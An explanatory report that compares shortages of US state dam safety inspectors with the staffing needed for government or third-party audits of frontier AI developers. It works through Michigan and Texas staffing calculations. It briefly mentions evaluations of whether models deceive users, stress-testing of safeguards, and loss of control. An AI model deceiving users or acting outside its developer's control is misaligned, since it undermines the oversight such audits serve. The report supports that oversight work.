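# What the shortage of state dam inspectors says about government capacity to audit AI developers

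## How dams are inspected and how AI developers are audited

State governments do most dam safety work in the United States. Their engineers inspect dams that other people own, approve plans to build or repair them, and in most states can make an owner lower the water behind a dam that looks unsafe. AI auditing is much younger. In an AI audit, outsiders examine the models, safeguards and safety claims of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), with access that the public lacks. In both cases, a fairly small technical staff judges something that somebody else built and that could kill people if it goes wrong. The states have done this with too few engineers for decades and have published figures on it, so their record is worth studying for anyone deciding how many people an AI audit body needs.

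### Who regulates dams, and what an inspector does

The US Army Corps of Engineers' National Inventory of Dams lists more than 91,000 dams. It covers dams at least 25 feet high that hold more than 15 acre-feet of water (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons), dams over 6 feet high that hold at least 50 acre-feet, and any dam whose failure would seriously threaten life or property. It leaves out thousands of smaller dams. Private owners hold 65.6% of the listed dams and local governments another 20%, according to *Dam Safety in the States* (2024) from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), which collects the national figures and reviews state programmes. A private owner may be a business or a lakeside neighbourhood association. The owner carries the liability and pays for the upkeep, as ASDSO's *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks* explains.

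States have authority over a little more than 71% of the dams in the inventory, according to *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role*, a briefing for Congress (Normand, 2023). Federal agencies look after the dams they own, which make up about 3% of the total but include some of the largest, such as Hoover Dam. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees nonfederal hydropower dams, and other federal agencies oversee dams at mines and nuclear sites. Some dams have no regulator because the law in certain states exempts their type.

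Regulators sort dams into three hazard classes according to what would happen if the dam failed. Normand gives the federal definitions and the count for each class in January 2023:

| Hazard class | Probable result of failure | Dams | Share of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | At least one death | 14,934 | 16% |
| Significant | No deaths, but economic or environmental damage, or loss of services such as water and power | 10,387 | 11% |
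| Low | No deaths; losses mostly confined to the owner | 54,819 | 60% |
| Undetermined | No class on record | 11,545 | 13% |

A dam's hazard class is based on the consequences of failure, not the dam's condition, so a high-hazard dam can be in excellent repair. In 2025, only 2,522 of 16,746 high-hazard dams, about 15%, were in poor or unsatisfactory condition, according to ASDSO. A dam can also move up a class without changing at all, because someone has built houses below it. This is the main reason the number of high-hazard dams rose from 9,921 in 2000 to 14,934 in 2023.

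A dam's hazard class often determines what the regulator can demand. High-hazard dams usually get more frequent inspections and need an emergency action plan, which sets out who warns whom and which areas would flood. In March 2019 an icy flood broke a hydropower dam in Nebraska, and one person died. Normand notes that the dam had no formal emergency plan because it was not classed as high-hazard.

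ASDSO's *State Dam Safety Regulatory Programs* describes what state engineers do besides inspecting dams. They review the plans before an owner builds or alters a dam, and issue the permit. They approve emergency plans and sometimes help rehearse them. If they find a dam unsafe, they can usually restrict how much water it holds, which is the quickest way to reduce the risk. They can also issue notices and orders, and work with the state's attorney general to sue. These powers vary considerably by state, and in some, officials have no recourse when an owner ignores an order to make repairs.

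States also differ in who inspects dams. In some, state engineers visit the dam and write up what the owner must fix. Others use an owner-inspection model, in which the owner hires the engineer and the state reviews the report. That choice affects how many staff the state needs, and the same choice has already come up in AI.

### What an AI audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an AI audit. An auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so an outsider who tests a public chatbot and publishes the results has done something useful but hasn't carried out an audit.

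An audit has several parts. Evaluations test what a model can or will do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users. To assess safeguards, auditors test how well the filters and monitoring around a model hold up when someone tries hard to get past them, so they want to run the model with the filters on and then off. To assess security, they check whether an intruder could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could then run it without any of the company's filters. Lastly, auditors check whether the company keeps its own safety policy. They read release checklists and records of decisions, and interview staff to find out whether people follow the written procedure.

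Brundage and colleagues insist on the last part because a company may have systems besides its best-known product, such as research models that only employees use, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything on sale. An auditor can correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

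How much access an auditor needs depends on how sure the reader of the report wants to be. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance:

- At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They test several versions through the developer's programming interface and see a limited set of internal documents.
- The next level takes months at least. It adds training and testing logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews across several departments.
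- The third is a standing engagement over several years, with full access to the inside of every model.
- The fourth aims to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

In January 2026 they judged that the lowest level was achievable, the second was a few months off, and the upper two still needed research. Any estimate of staff depends on the level, since an audit can mean a few weeks' work on one system or auditors permanently based in the developer's building.

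Most outside testing so far has been voluntary. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (called CAISI until 2026), and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, have tested models before release by agreement with the developers. Those tests have found problems that the developers then fixed. But the developer decides whether a test happens and has a large say in its timing, its scope and what anyone may publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. That leaves out the government tests, though those have also depended on the companies' consent.

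In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring AI developers to be audited (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York require developers to disclose their safety practices but not to undergo an audit. The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. From 2028, they must be audited every year.

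The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report, and send that version to the state. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

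The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. This is close to the owner-inspection model for dams. The state doesn't have to employ the auditors, but someone in state government must still be able to read their reports critically.

The European Union instead lets the European Commission's AI Office act when it sees a need, with no fixed yearly audit. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office can also commission outside evaluators, who may see source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually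 Have?* The Commission says its first choice is to hold technical discussions with developers.

### 173 dams per inspector, and a handful of companies

In 2023 the average state had about 1,734 regulated dams and about 10 inspectors, according to ASDSO's roadmap, so each inspector was responsible for about 173 dams in addition to any new construction. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Ten auditors would be enough to assign two to each company. By these numbers alone, AI seems far easier to inspect than dams.

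One good reason to distrust that conclusion is that the average of 173 dams per inspector is a poor guide to how much pressing work an inspector has. State programmes vary widely, from two full-time staff to more than 80, according to ASDSO. The number of dams is also uncertain. ASDSO counts 86,538 state-regulated dams, which would be 94% of the inventory, while Normand's share of 71% comes to about 65,000. The larger figure probably includes dams too small for the inventory. Using the smaller one would reduce the average to about 130 per inspector. More important, most dams are in the low-hazard class. ASDSO counts 13,421 high-hazard dams under state regulation, or about 27 per inspector if the 50 states have about 500 inspectors between them.

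The AI figure, by contrast, understates the work because it counts companies. Each company has many models, each with many versions, and they change. A dam changes little in a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks" because the developer has altered a filter, connected a new tool or replaced the model. An audit also needs specialists in at least computer security, model testing and corporate governance, and two people are unlikely to cover all of these fields.

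Does the small number of companies at least make government auditing feasible? Khan thinks it may. With about five developers, she argues, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than waiting for a private auditing industry to grow from nothing. Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private firms under public supervision, on the grounds that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to adapt as fast as the companies do. (Several of the paper's contributors work for private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but they aren't disinterested.)

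The two positions are closer than they sound, because Khan accepts that the government currently lacks the access, methods and talent, and says that it could acquire them. Whether it can do so at a realistic price depends on pay, recruitment and budgets, not on the ratio of inspectors to companies.

### Three meanings of "lagging"

When people say that government lags behind AI developers, they may mean that it has too few staff, that its findings arrive too late, or that it understands the technology poorly. An agency can have one of these problems without the others.

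The dam figures show a shortage of staff, which two of the calculations below measure. The staffing gap is the number of staff the workload requires divided by the number in post, so a programme that needs 20 inspectors and has 10 has a gap of 2. The time lag is the number of years since the present number of staff would last have been enough. A time lag of ten years means that the workload outgrew the staff ten years ago, not that inspectors report ten years late or that their knowledge is ten years old.

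Lateness has to be measured differently, by comparing how long an audit takes with how long its findings stay valid. For dams, the nearest equivalent is the share of high-hazard inspections that states complete on schedule, which ASDSO tracks. The margin is much smaller for AI. A yearly audit can establish whether a company followed its own procedures over the year, but its test results may describe a model that the company has since replaced.

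Delay also does more harm when governments are still waiting for the evidence they need to write rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench bad policies by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. California's disclosure law is an attempt to gather the evidence sooner.

A staff shortage can cause delays. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring CAISSI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but if CAISSI missed the proposal's deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the agency had the people and tools to keep up. With too few evaluators, CAISSI would deliver its findings too late to inform the release.

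Poor understanding is the hardest of the three to quantify. According to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control (a model acting outside its developer's command) or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), and even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks and weapons lack a common method.

Dam safety has a milder version of this problem. Engineers still design large dams using estimates of the greatest possible rainfall, which ASDSO notes that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine consider outdated. But the engineers have a method and know roughly how to improve it. Staffing calculations don't capture this kind of lag, because they add up person-days (one day's work by one person) on the assumption that each person knows what to test. Extra staff would help only if some of them worked on developing the tests.

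## How to calculate the number of inspectors a programme needs

A programme can estimate how many inspectors it needs by multiplying the number of times its staff must do each task in a year by the person-days the task takes, then adding up the results. It then allows for training and leave, and divides the total by the working days in a year. Small changes in these inputs can raise or lower the estimate by several posts.

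A published review of Michigan's dam safety programme shows every step of the calculation. A team from ASDSO (2020) reviewed the programme at the state's request in the summer of 2020, a few months after Michigan's Edenville Dam failed. The team found two engineers and a part-time manager responsible for 1,069 dams. Together they made up 2.3 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working year. The team concluded that the programme needed 11 FTE.

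### Michigan's sum, line by line

Michigan uses the owner-inspection model, so for existing dams its engineers mostly review reports that other engineers have written. The reviewers estimated their yearly work like this:

| Task | Sum | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Review owners' inspection reports on high-hazard dams | 93 reports × 2 days | 186 |
| Follow up problems found in inspections | 10% of 328 inspections × 2 days | 65 |
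| Review in-depth re-evaluations of high-hazard dams | 5 × 10 days | 50 |
| Review an application for a new dam | 1 × 25 days | 25 |
| Review applications to rehabilitate dams | 35 × 10 days | 350 |
| Review emergency action plans | 100 × 2 days | 200 |
| Issue violation notices | 30 × 3 days | 90 |
| Visit a new dam during construction | 15 visits × 2 days | 30 |
| Visit rehabilitation work | 35 dams × 8 visits × 2 days | 560 |
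| **Total** | | **1,556** |

Training adds 5%, and holidays and leave add another 10%, which brings the total to 1,790 person-days. The reviewers divided that by 260, the number of weekdays in a year, and got 6.9 FTE.

The *Model State Dam Safety Program Manual* (2022), which ASDSO wrote with the Federal Emergency Management Agency as a template for the states, instead subtracts weekends, 12 holidays and 15 days of leave from the year, and divides the workload by the remaining 234 days. Michigan needs about seven engineers by either method. Adding 10% for leave and then dividing by 234 counts the leave twice and gives 7.6.

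The reviewers rounded 6.9 up to seven engineers and added a supervisor and a clerk. They calculated enforcement separately. Thirty cases at 15 person-days each take 450 person-days, which requires two full-time officers after allowing for training and leave and brings the total to 11 staff.

The figure of 11 also depends on Michigan paying a consulting firm for 380 person-days a year, or about 1.75 FTE with training and leave. The firm would review the inspection reports on significant- and low-hazard dams, inspect 30 dams that the state or a municipality owns, and visit dam removals. The reviewers also assign the firm four re-evaluations, which take 40 person-days, but leave them out of its total. The work therefore needs nearly 13 people, and a state that hired 11 without such a contract would be short of staff.

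Michigan needed 11 staff and had 2.3, so its staffing gap, the ratio of the two, was 4.8. That overstates how far the programme had fallen behind on its existing duties, because much of the work the 11 would do was new. Visits during construction account for 590 of the 1,556 person-days, and Michigan's engineers made no such visits, only a walk-through when a project was finished. The reviewers also assumed yearly inspections of high-hazard dams, as ASDSO recommends, when Michigan's rules required one every three years.

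The same calculation can be done for the old duties alone. This version leaves out the construction visits and re-evaluations, uses Michigan's own inspection intervals, and returns the firm's reviews and inspections to the state's engineers. With the same times per task, the total is about 1,100 person-days, or just under five engineers. Michigan had two, less than half the number it needed even for the work it already required of them.

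### How far to trust the answer

Three of the assumptions listed at the start of the appendix don't match the numbers used in its calculation. The list has 50 emergency plans a year, 30 rehabilitations and 20 violation notices, but the calculation uses 100, 35 and 30. With the listed numbers, the engineers' work falls from 1,556 to 1,296 person-days, and the number of engineers needed falls from 6.9 FTE to 5.7. Enforcement would need about 1.3 officers instead of two. Altogether, Michigan would need nine people instead of 11.

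Rehabilitations affect the result most. Each one takes 10 person-days to review and 16 to visit, so 35 take 910 person-days, well over half the total. The state has little control over how many owners apply. Michigan reported that owners finished safety repairs at 17 dams in 2018, and at that rate the state would need about two fewer engineers. But the reviewers wanted the state to enforce its rules much more strictly, which would presumably lead more owners to apply.

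The time each task takes is also uncertain. ASDSO's manual allows 5 to 20 person-days for reviewing a modification to a dam, and recommends 2 to 10 construction visits at 2 person-days each. Across those ranges, 35 rehabilitations could require 1.4 to 6.2 FTE.

An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out a task. The manual recommends checking each dam's hazard class at regular intervals, for example every 20 years, in case people have moved in below the dam, and it allows 10 person-days per check. Michigan's calculation doesn't include these checks, which would take about 535 person-days a year, or 2.4 more engineers. This is twice the effect of the mismatched assumptions.

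A total in person-days also hides some practical limits:

- **Specialist knowledge.** The manual lists six technical specialties that a programme needs, including hydrology, geotechnical engineering and structural engineering. Two engineers are unlikely to cover them all, however light their workload.
- **Experience.** New staff without a background in dam safety can take two years or more to train, but they count as full FTEs from their first day.
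- **Emergencies.** The manual's own example allows 15 person-days a year for responding to them. A state may go several years without a serious one and then have several in the same storm.

Even so, Michigan clearly needed more engineers. Under the listed assumptions, and with the manual's shortest time for every rehabilitation, it would still need about 3.5, and it had two. The estimate isn't precise enough to tell whether it needed six or seven. An agency asking for money would do better to give a range, publish every line of the calculation, and say which one affects the total most. It should also replace guesses with records as soon as it can. Michigan already had a system for logging staff time by project, so a year of careful logging would have shown how long a review takes.

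### Why dams per inspector misleads

The ratio of dams to inspectors is much quicker to calculate. ASDSO's *Texas Dam Safety Performance Report* (2023) compares the state's regulated dams and high-hazard dams per FTE with the national averages. According to the report, a figure well above average can indicate that a state needs more staff.

Figures that ASDSO collected for the Michigan review show how unreliable that indication is. The staff numbers below include posts paid for by federal grants, and the last three columns divide each state's figures by its staff:

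| State | Regulated dams | Staff (FTE) | Dams per FTE | High-hazard dams per FTE | Inspections due in 2018 per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 3,942 | 3.0 | 1,314 | 29 | 24 |
| Michigan | 1,061 | 3.1 | 342 | 29 | 64 |
| Ohio | 1,478 | 12.25 | 121 | 30 | 24 |
| Pennsylvania | 3,382 | 25.0 | 135 | 30 | 60 |

Iowa's dam safety staff have eleven times as many dams per FTE as Ohio's, but the same number of inspections due per FTE. This is because 92% of Iowa's dams are low-hazard, and the state has no regular schedule for inspecting those.

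Counting only high-hazard dams removes that distortion and makes all four states look alike, but their workloads differ because they inspect at different intervals. Pennsylvania's high-hazard dams are due for inspection every year and Ohio's every five years, which is the main reason Pennsylvania has two and a half times as many inspections due per employee as Ohio.

Inspections per employee is a better measure, but it doesn't separate inspections by state staff from those by engineers the dam owners hire, and the table includes both. ASDSO's manual allows 4 person-days for state staff to inspect a high-hazard dam, including travel and the report. When the owner hires the engineer, the manual estimates that one state engineer can review 250 to 400 reports a year and still attend a fifth of the inspections, which is less than one person-day per report.

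The manual's worked example shows how much this affects a whole programme. In the example, a state has 300 dams, 100 of them high-hazard, and its own staff do practically everything. The work takes 2,940 person-days a year, so the state needs 13 people, or one for every 23 dams. Michigan's recommended staff of 11 would have 97 dams each. Yet the two programmes have almost the same number of high-hazard dams and, counting Michigan's contractor, need almost the same number of people.

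If the imaginary state made owners hire the inspectors, it would need about two fewer posts. Routine inspections take 524 of its person-days, or 2.2 FTE, and reviewing owners' reports instead would take about half an FTE. The state would still do most of the work, including visiting construction sites (640 person-days), reviewing designs (331) and pursuing owners who break the rules (240).

### Turning a shortage into a time lag

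A programme's time lag follows from its staffing gap and the growth of its workload:

**Time lag = ln(staff needed ÷ staff in post) ÷ yearly growth rate of the workload**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that the workload grows by a steady percentage each year and that the staff needed grows in proportion. The time lag is how many years ago the present staff would have been enough. A programme with half the staff it needs has a time lag of about 35 years if its workload grows by 2% a year, but only seven years if it grows by 10%.

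The Texas Administrative Code requires an inspection every five years for high- and significant-hazard dams, and for low-hazard dams only if they are large. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) runs the programme. According to TCEQ's *Resource Needs for the Dam Safety Program* (2021), the number of high- and significant-hazard dams in this cycle rose from 1,568 at the end of fiscal year 2014 to 1,806 at the end of fiscal year 2020, largely because of new building downstream. The programme had 26 staff throughout that period, and TCEQ estimated that it needed at least 37.

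The number of staff needed is 1.42 times the number in post, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.353. The natural logarithm of 1,806 ÷ 1,568 is 0.141, which over six years gives a growth rate of 2.36% a year. Dividing 0.353 by 0.0236 gives a time lag of about 15 years.

That is probably too long, because the 37 posts cover more than the five-year cycle. They include inspecting dams in poor condition every two years. They also include work that the State Auditor's Office had found lacking in 2020, such as following up on maintenance and getting owners to submit and rehearse emergency plans. New duties like these raise the number of staff needed at once, but the formula treats the increase as the result of years of growth. TCEQ doesn't say how many of the 11 extra posts are for which duty. (In one place it justifies all 11 by the five-year cycle alone.)

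The inspection record allows a rough check. By the end of fiscal year 2020, TCEQ had completed 89% of the inspections in the cycle. If finishing the other 11% would have taken proportionally more staff, 29 people would have been enough, and the time lag would be about five years. Five years is probably too short, because the staff seem from the auditors' findings to have kept up with inspections partly by neglecting other work. The time lag for Texas was therefore between five and 15 years, depending mostly on which duties one counts.

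Twenty-six people may not have been enough in 2006. ENR's *TCEQ Increases High and Significant Hazard Dam Inspections*, an article from about 2009 in a construction trade magazine, counts 1,735 high- and significant-hazard dams, more than in 2014. The number probably fell because the legislature exempted many smaller private dams in 2011. The 15-year lag means 15 years of growth at the recent rate, and the real history may have been quite different.

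The formula also becomes unstable when growth slows. By June 2025 Texas had 36 dam safety staff and 1,869 high- and significant-hazard dams under full regulation, according to *Dam Safety Updates*, a TCEQ presentation (Lancaster, 2025). If the need had grown in line with the dams, it would have risen from 37 people to about 38, and the staffing gap (need divided by staff) would have been only 1.06. The workload had grown by 0.7% a year since 2020. For the same shortage of about two people, the formula gives a time lag of 8.5 years at that rate and 2.6 years at the earlier rate.

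Even the number of staff in post needs checking, because agencies sometimes count positions rather than people. Lancaster's earlier presentation, *Dam Safety Program Updates*, listed 36 positions, four of them vacant. With 32 people at work, the staffing gap would have been about 1.2. The staffing gap is a safer basis for deciding how many people to hire than a time lag, which means little without the growth rate and the list of duties.

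## Why state dam programmes stayed short of staff

State budgets for dam safety rose by about 60% in the ten years to 2023, according to ASDSO. The shortage of engineers persisted because prices and workloads also rose, and because many programmes had too few people to begin with. A programme with half the staff it needs will still have only half in 2050 if its staff and workload both grow by 2% a year.

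### Did resources outpace the work?

The simplest national measure of the work is the number of high-hazard dams under state regulation. ASDSO gives the number for four years, and ASDSO's *Dam Safety State Performance Reports* add one for 2019:

| Year | State-regulated high-hazard dams | Average yearly growth since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,525 | |
| 2010 | 11,202 | 3.3% |
| 2015 | 11,949 | 1.3% |
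| 2019 | 12,887 | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 13,421 | 1.0% |

That is a rise of 41% in 18 years, and very little of it came from new dams. Between 2019 and 2023, the total number of state-regulated dams grew by 1.6%, while the number of high-hazard dams grew by 4.1%.

The 60% increase in budgets was only about 22% after inflation, because US consumer prices rose by about 31% between 2013 and 2023. The number of high-hazard dams rose by about 15% over the same period (with the 2013 figure estimated from the 2010 to 2015 trend). Real funding per high-hazard dam therefore rose by roughly 6%. By this measure, funding grew faster than the work, but not by enough to close a serious gap.

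Staff numbers are harder to track because ASDSO charts the national totals without giving the figures. The average of about 10 inspectors per state implies roughly 500 nationwide in 2023. The average state budget was $1.57 million, or about $157,000 per inspector, so pay and related costs must take up most of the money. If so, staff numbers probably grew by about a fifth over the decade, in line with the inflation-adjusted budget.

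Whether 500 inspectors are enough depends heavily on which inspection standard the states are supposed to meet, and a national staffing gap means little until someone specifies one. ASDSO calculated that Michigan needed nearly 13 people, including a contractor's staff, for 93 high-hazard dams. At that rate the states would need about 1,800 people, more than 3.5 times as many as they have. The Texas regulator, TCEQ, asked for 37 people to cover 1,806 high- and significant-hazard dams. At that rate about 520 people could cover every such dam in the national inventory, including those that states don't regulate, and the gap would almost vanish. Both extrapolations are crude, and they rest on different standards. Michigan's reviewers assumed yearly inspections of high-hazard dams and frequent visits to building sites, while Texas inspects every five years.

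The number of dams also doesn't reflect their condition. ASDSO reports that 6% of state-regulated high-hazard dams needed repair in 2005 and 19% in 2024. Some of that increase comes from better records, because states reported totals that ASDSO calls anecdotal before the national inventory began collecting condition ratings in 2009. At the end of 2023, states rated 2,434 of their high-hazard dams as poor or unsatisfactory. Michigan's reviewers allowed 26 person-days to approve and visit each rehabilitation, so overseeing repairs to all 2,434 would take about 270 FTE for one year. That is more than half of all state inspectors, although no state would do the work in a single year.

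National averages also obscure large differences between state budgets. In 2023, California budgeted $24 million, nearly a third of the national total of about $78 million, while the other 49 states averaged about $1.1 million. Alabama, the only state without a chapter in ASDSO's performance reports, budgeted nothing.

States' legal powers improved more clearly than their staffing did. ASDSO scores state programmes against a national model, using yes/no questions about what each state has the authority to do. The average score rose from 59% in 1989 to 77% in 2010 and 80% in 2020. The enforcement score rose from 66% to 93%, the highest of any category, but a state can score well without using its enforcement powers. In Michigan, ASDSO's reviewers found that for decades the programme had seldom pursued violations rigorously, and they called minimal enforcement the accepted practice.

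### Michigan, 2006 to 2026

In 2006 ASDSO informally audited Michigan's programme and recommended two more full-time staff. In 2016 a state infrastructure commission estimated that better dam records, planning tools and support for repairs and removals would cost $227 million over 20 years, but its recommendation did not include staff. In 2018 the American Society of Civil Engineers repeated the call for more people, noting that the programme had 3.3 full-time-equivalent staff. By the summer of 2020 it had 2.3, for more than 1,000 dams. The two figures may count shared posts differently, but Michigan still had only two dam safety engineers 14 years after the audit.

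On May 19, 2020, after heavy rain, the Edenville Dam failed, and the water it released brought down the Sanford Dam below it. Some 10,000 people had to leave their homes, and the damage came to about $200 million, according to the Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy, or EGLE (2021). (Whether more inspectors would have prevented this is a separate question.)

The diagnosis then came quickly. Governor Gretchen Whitmer ordered an investigation eight days after the failure. ASDSO published its review in September 2020, recommending 11 staff, and in February 2021 a 19-person task force made 86 recommendations. EGLE estimated that carrying these out would take 12.65 full-time-equivalent staff and $1.9 million a year, or about $150,000 per post. Its staffing estimate was close to ASDSO's calculation of nearly 13 people.

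EGLE hired one new engineer in December 2020, another in March 2021 and a third in June. By July it had a separate dam safety unit with five full-time staff and a budget of about $750,000 a year, roughly double the previous budget, according to the Mining Gazette's *Dam Safety Unit doubles staff to bolster enforcement, compliance efforts*. Luke Trumble, one of the two engineers in 2020 and by then its head, told Homsi in 2025 that the unit had eight staff (*How dam safety has changed 5 years after the mid-Michigan floods*). The July 2026 state budget added four more posts (House 2026, *Dam safety reforms, millions for repairs advance in Michigan Legislature*).

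| Date | Dam safety staff | Staffing gap if 11 are needed | Staffing gap if 12.65 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| July 2021 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| After the July 2026 budget | 12, if EGLE fills every new post and loses nobody | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The last column is probably the better guide, because ASDSO's figure of 11 assumed that a consulting firm would do some of the work.

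Michigan took about 15 years to hire the two extra engineers recommended in 2006, but hired them within ten months of the dam's failure. The budget did not fully fund the larger recommendation of September 2020 until five years and ten months later. Recruiting and training a working team will take longer still.

Changing the law took as long as adding staff, and was still not quite finished by December 2026. The task force had recommended stricter flood standards, more frequent inspections and proof that owners could afford to maintain their dams. Bills to that effect stalled until floods in the spring of 2026 caused more failures and near-failures, according to Kelly House (2026) in *Long-awaited dam safety reforms move closer to law after Michigan Senate vote*. Legislators sent the first of two bills to Governor Gretchen Whitmer on October 1. The second passed by 88 votes to 9 on December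 1, five years and nine months after the task force's report. Whitmer had not yet signed it when Hermani (2026) reported the vote in *Michigan dam safety reforms sent to Gretchen Whitmer for signature*.

The first posts came faster because EGLE could create them without a new law, whereas stricter standards needed a majority in both chambers. Trumble told Homsi that the department moved money within its budget straight after the failures and authorised two positions. An agency that can reallocate money may therefore respond to a shock within months, but only on a small scale and under its existing powers.

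Twelve people may not be enough for long. Much of the country requires a high-hazard dam to withstand the largest flood thought possible at its site, and Michigan's standard is less than half as strict. Trumble expects a stronger law to put some dams that now comply in violation, which would mean more enforcement work for his staff. ASDSO's calculation allowed for yearly inspections but only 30 violation notices and 35 rehabilitations a year, while hundreds of Michigan's dams fall short of the national flood standard, according to House.

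### Cutting the list in Texas, falling behind in New Jersey

A legislature can also narrow a staffing gap by giving inspectors less to do. Between 2011 and 2013 the Texas legislature exempted more than 3,000 dams from state safety regulation. The exemption covers private dams that hold under 500 acre-feet, aren't classed as high-hazard and are in less populous counties.

The exemption left each of the 26 staff that TCEQ had in the following years with about 115 fewer dams. It saved much less work than that suggests, because Texas has no inspection schedule for small low-hazard dams, which probably made up many of the exempt dams. The number of high- and significant-hazard dams, which do have a schedule, fell 10%, from 1,735 in about 2009 to 1,568 in 2014. Without the exemption, the number would presumably have risen as new dams were built. If it had grown at the 2.36% a year that Texas saw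 afterwards, it would have reached about 1,950 by 2014, so the law may have removed as much as a fifth of the scheduled inspections.

The exemption also creates a problem that staffing figures don't measure. If someone builds houses below an exempt dam, the dam may become high-hazard and no longer qualify for the exemption. But somebody has to notice the houses and reclassify the dam, and the state has less reason to look at dams it doesn't regulate.

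New Jersey left dams on its list but didn't keep up with inspecting them. An audit found that 37% of 1,728 dams, about 640, were overdue for inspection. This is hard to reconcile with ASDSO's performance reports, which describe the inspection of high-hazard dams as a strength of state programmes nationally. The likeliest explanation is that the New Jersey figure covers dams of every class. A programme short of staff would sensibly inspect high-hazard dams first and let the others wait, and a national statistic that covers only high-hazard dams would not show the delay.

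A state can be good at financing dam repairs and still be late with inspections, as New Jersey has been. ASDSO's reviewers pointed Michigan to New Jersey and Pennsylvania as examples of how much grants and cheap loans can do to get dams repaired.

### Who causes the work and who pays for it

The workload grows mostly because developers build houses below old dams and local authorities approve them, though neither group deals with dam regulators. ASDSO notes that these regulators generally have no control over zoning or over what developers do with their land, and that some developers and zoning officials don't know the dam is there. The new houses bring sales for the developer and taxes for the town, but they also mean stricter requirements for the dam's owner and another high-hazard dam for the state to inspect.

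The growth in inspection work is easy to underestimate because it comes from a few extra dams at a time. States gained 3,896 high-hazard dams between 2005 and 2023, or about four per state each year, and no single year's increase would have looked like a reason to hire someone. At the four person-days that ASDSO's model manual allows for a state inspection, visiting all of the additional dams once a year would take about 67 FTE. That is more than one new post for the average state, not counting the time needed to review emergency plans or follow up on repairs.

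Inspections can also leave voters with repair costs. When an inspector finds a serious defect, the dam's owner has to pay for the repair, which can cost millions of dollars. Michigan's 2,600 dams need about $1 billion of work, according to Hermani. Legislators there put repair money into the 2026 budget partly to address worries that higher standards would force communities to make upgrades they couldn't afford. Representative Bill Schuette, who sponsored one of the reform bills, said that funding was part of the reason the reforms passed.

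This suggests that a shortage of inspectors can suit some of the people they would visit. Nothing in the Michigan record shows that legislators kept programmes small on purpose, but an owner who would lose money from a stricter inspection has a clear reason to object, while people downstream may not know that they live below a dam. Trumble's account of Michigan's grants fits this reading. About 60 projects received money, and he told Homsi that the grants let his staff offer owners help before threatening them with enforcement.

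### Why money follows disasters

Politicians get more credit for disaster relief than for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of American presidential elections. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although by its estimate a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If that is right, an elected official who moves money from relief to preparedness greatly benefits the public but loses votes.

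The finding may not carry over exactly to dam inspectors. Healy and Malhotra studied federal money and votes for president, and a state dam programme costs so little that few voters could know whether its budget had gone up. That probably makes the problem worse. A flood barrier is at least visible, whereas an extra engineer reviewing reports in Lansing is not, and if the engineer does the job well nothing happens. (The $15 figure is for preparedness in general and shouldn't be used to value an inspector.)

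Dam failures that get public attention are also rare in any one state. States reported 270 failures between January 2010 and April 2020, or about 26 a year nationally, so the average state has one about every two years. Most do little harm. Michigan has had more than 300 failures over its history, according to ASDSO's reviewers, and most involved low-hazard dams. A legislator could serve for a decade without hearing of a dam failure that killed anybody or flooded a town.

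The response to a bad dam failure can be large. California set up one of the earliest state programmes in the 1920s, after the St. Francis Dam failed and killed more than 400 people, and the programme now has the largest budget in the country. A series of failures in the 1970s drew the attention of other states and the federal government. Michigan's legislature appropriated about $43 million for repair grants for fiscal year 2022, plus $6 million for emergencies. The $43 million equals more than 22 years of funding for the staff that EGLE said it needed.

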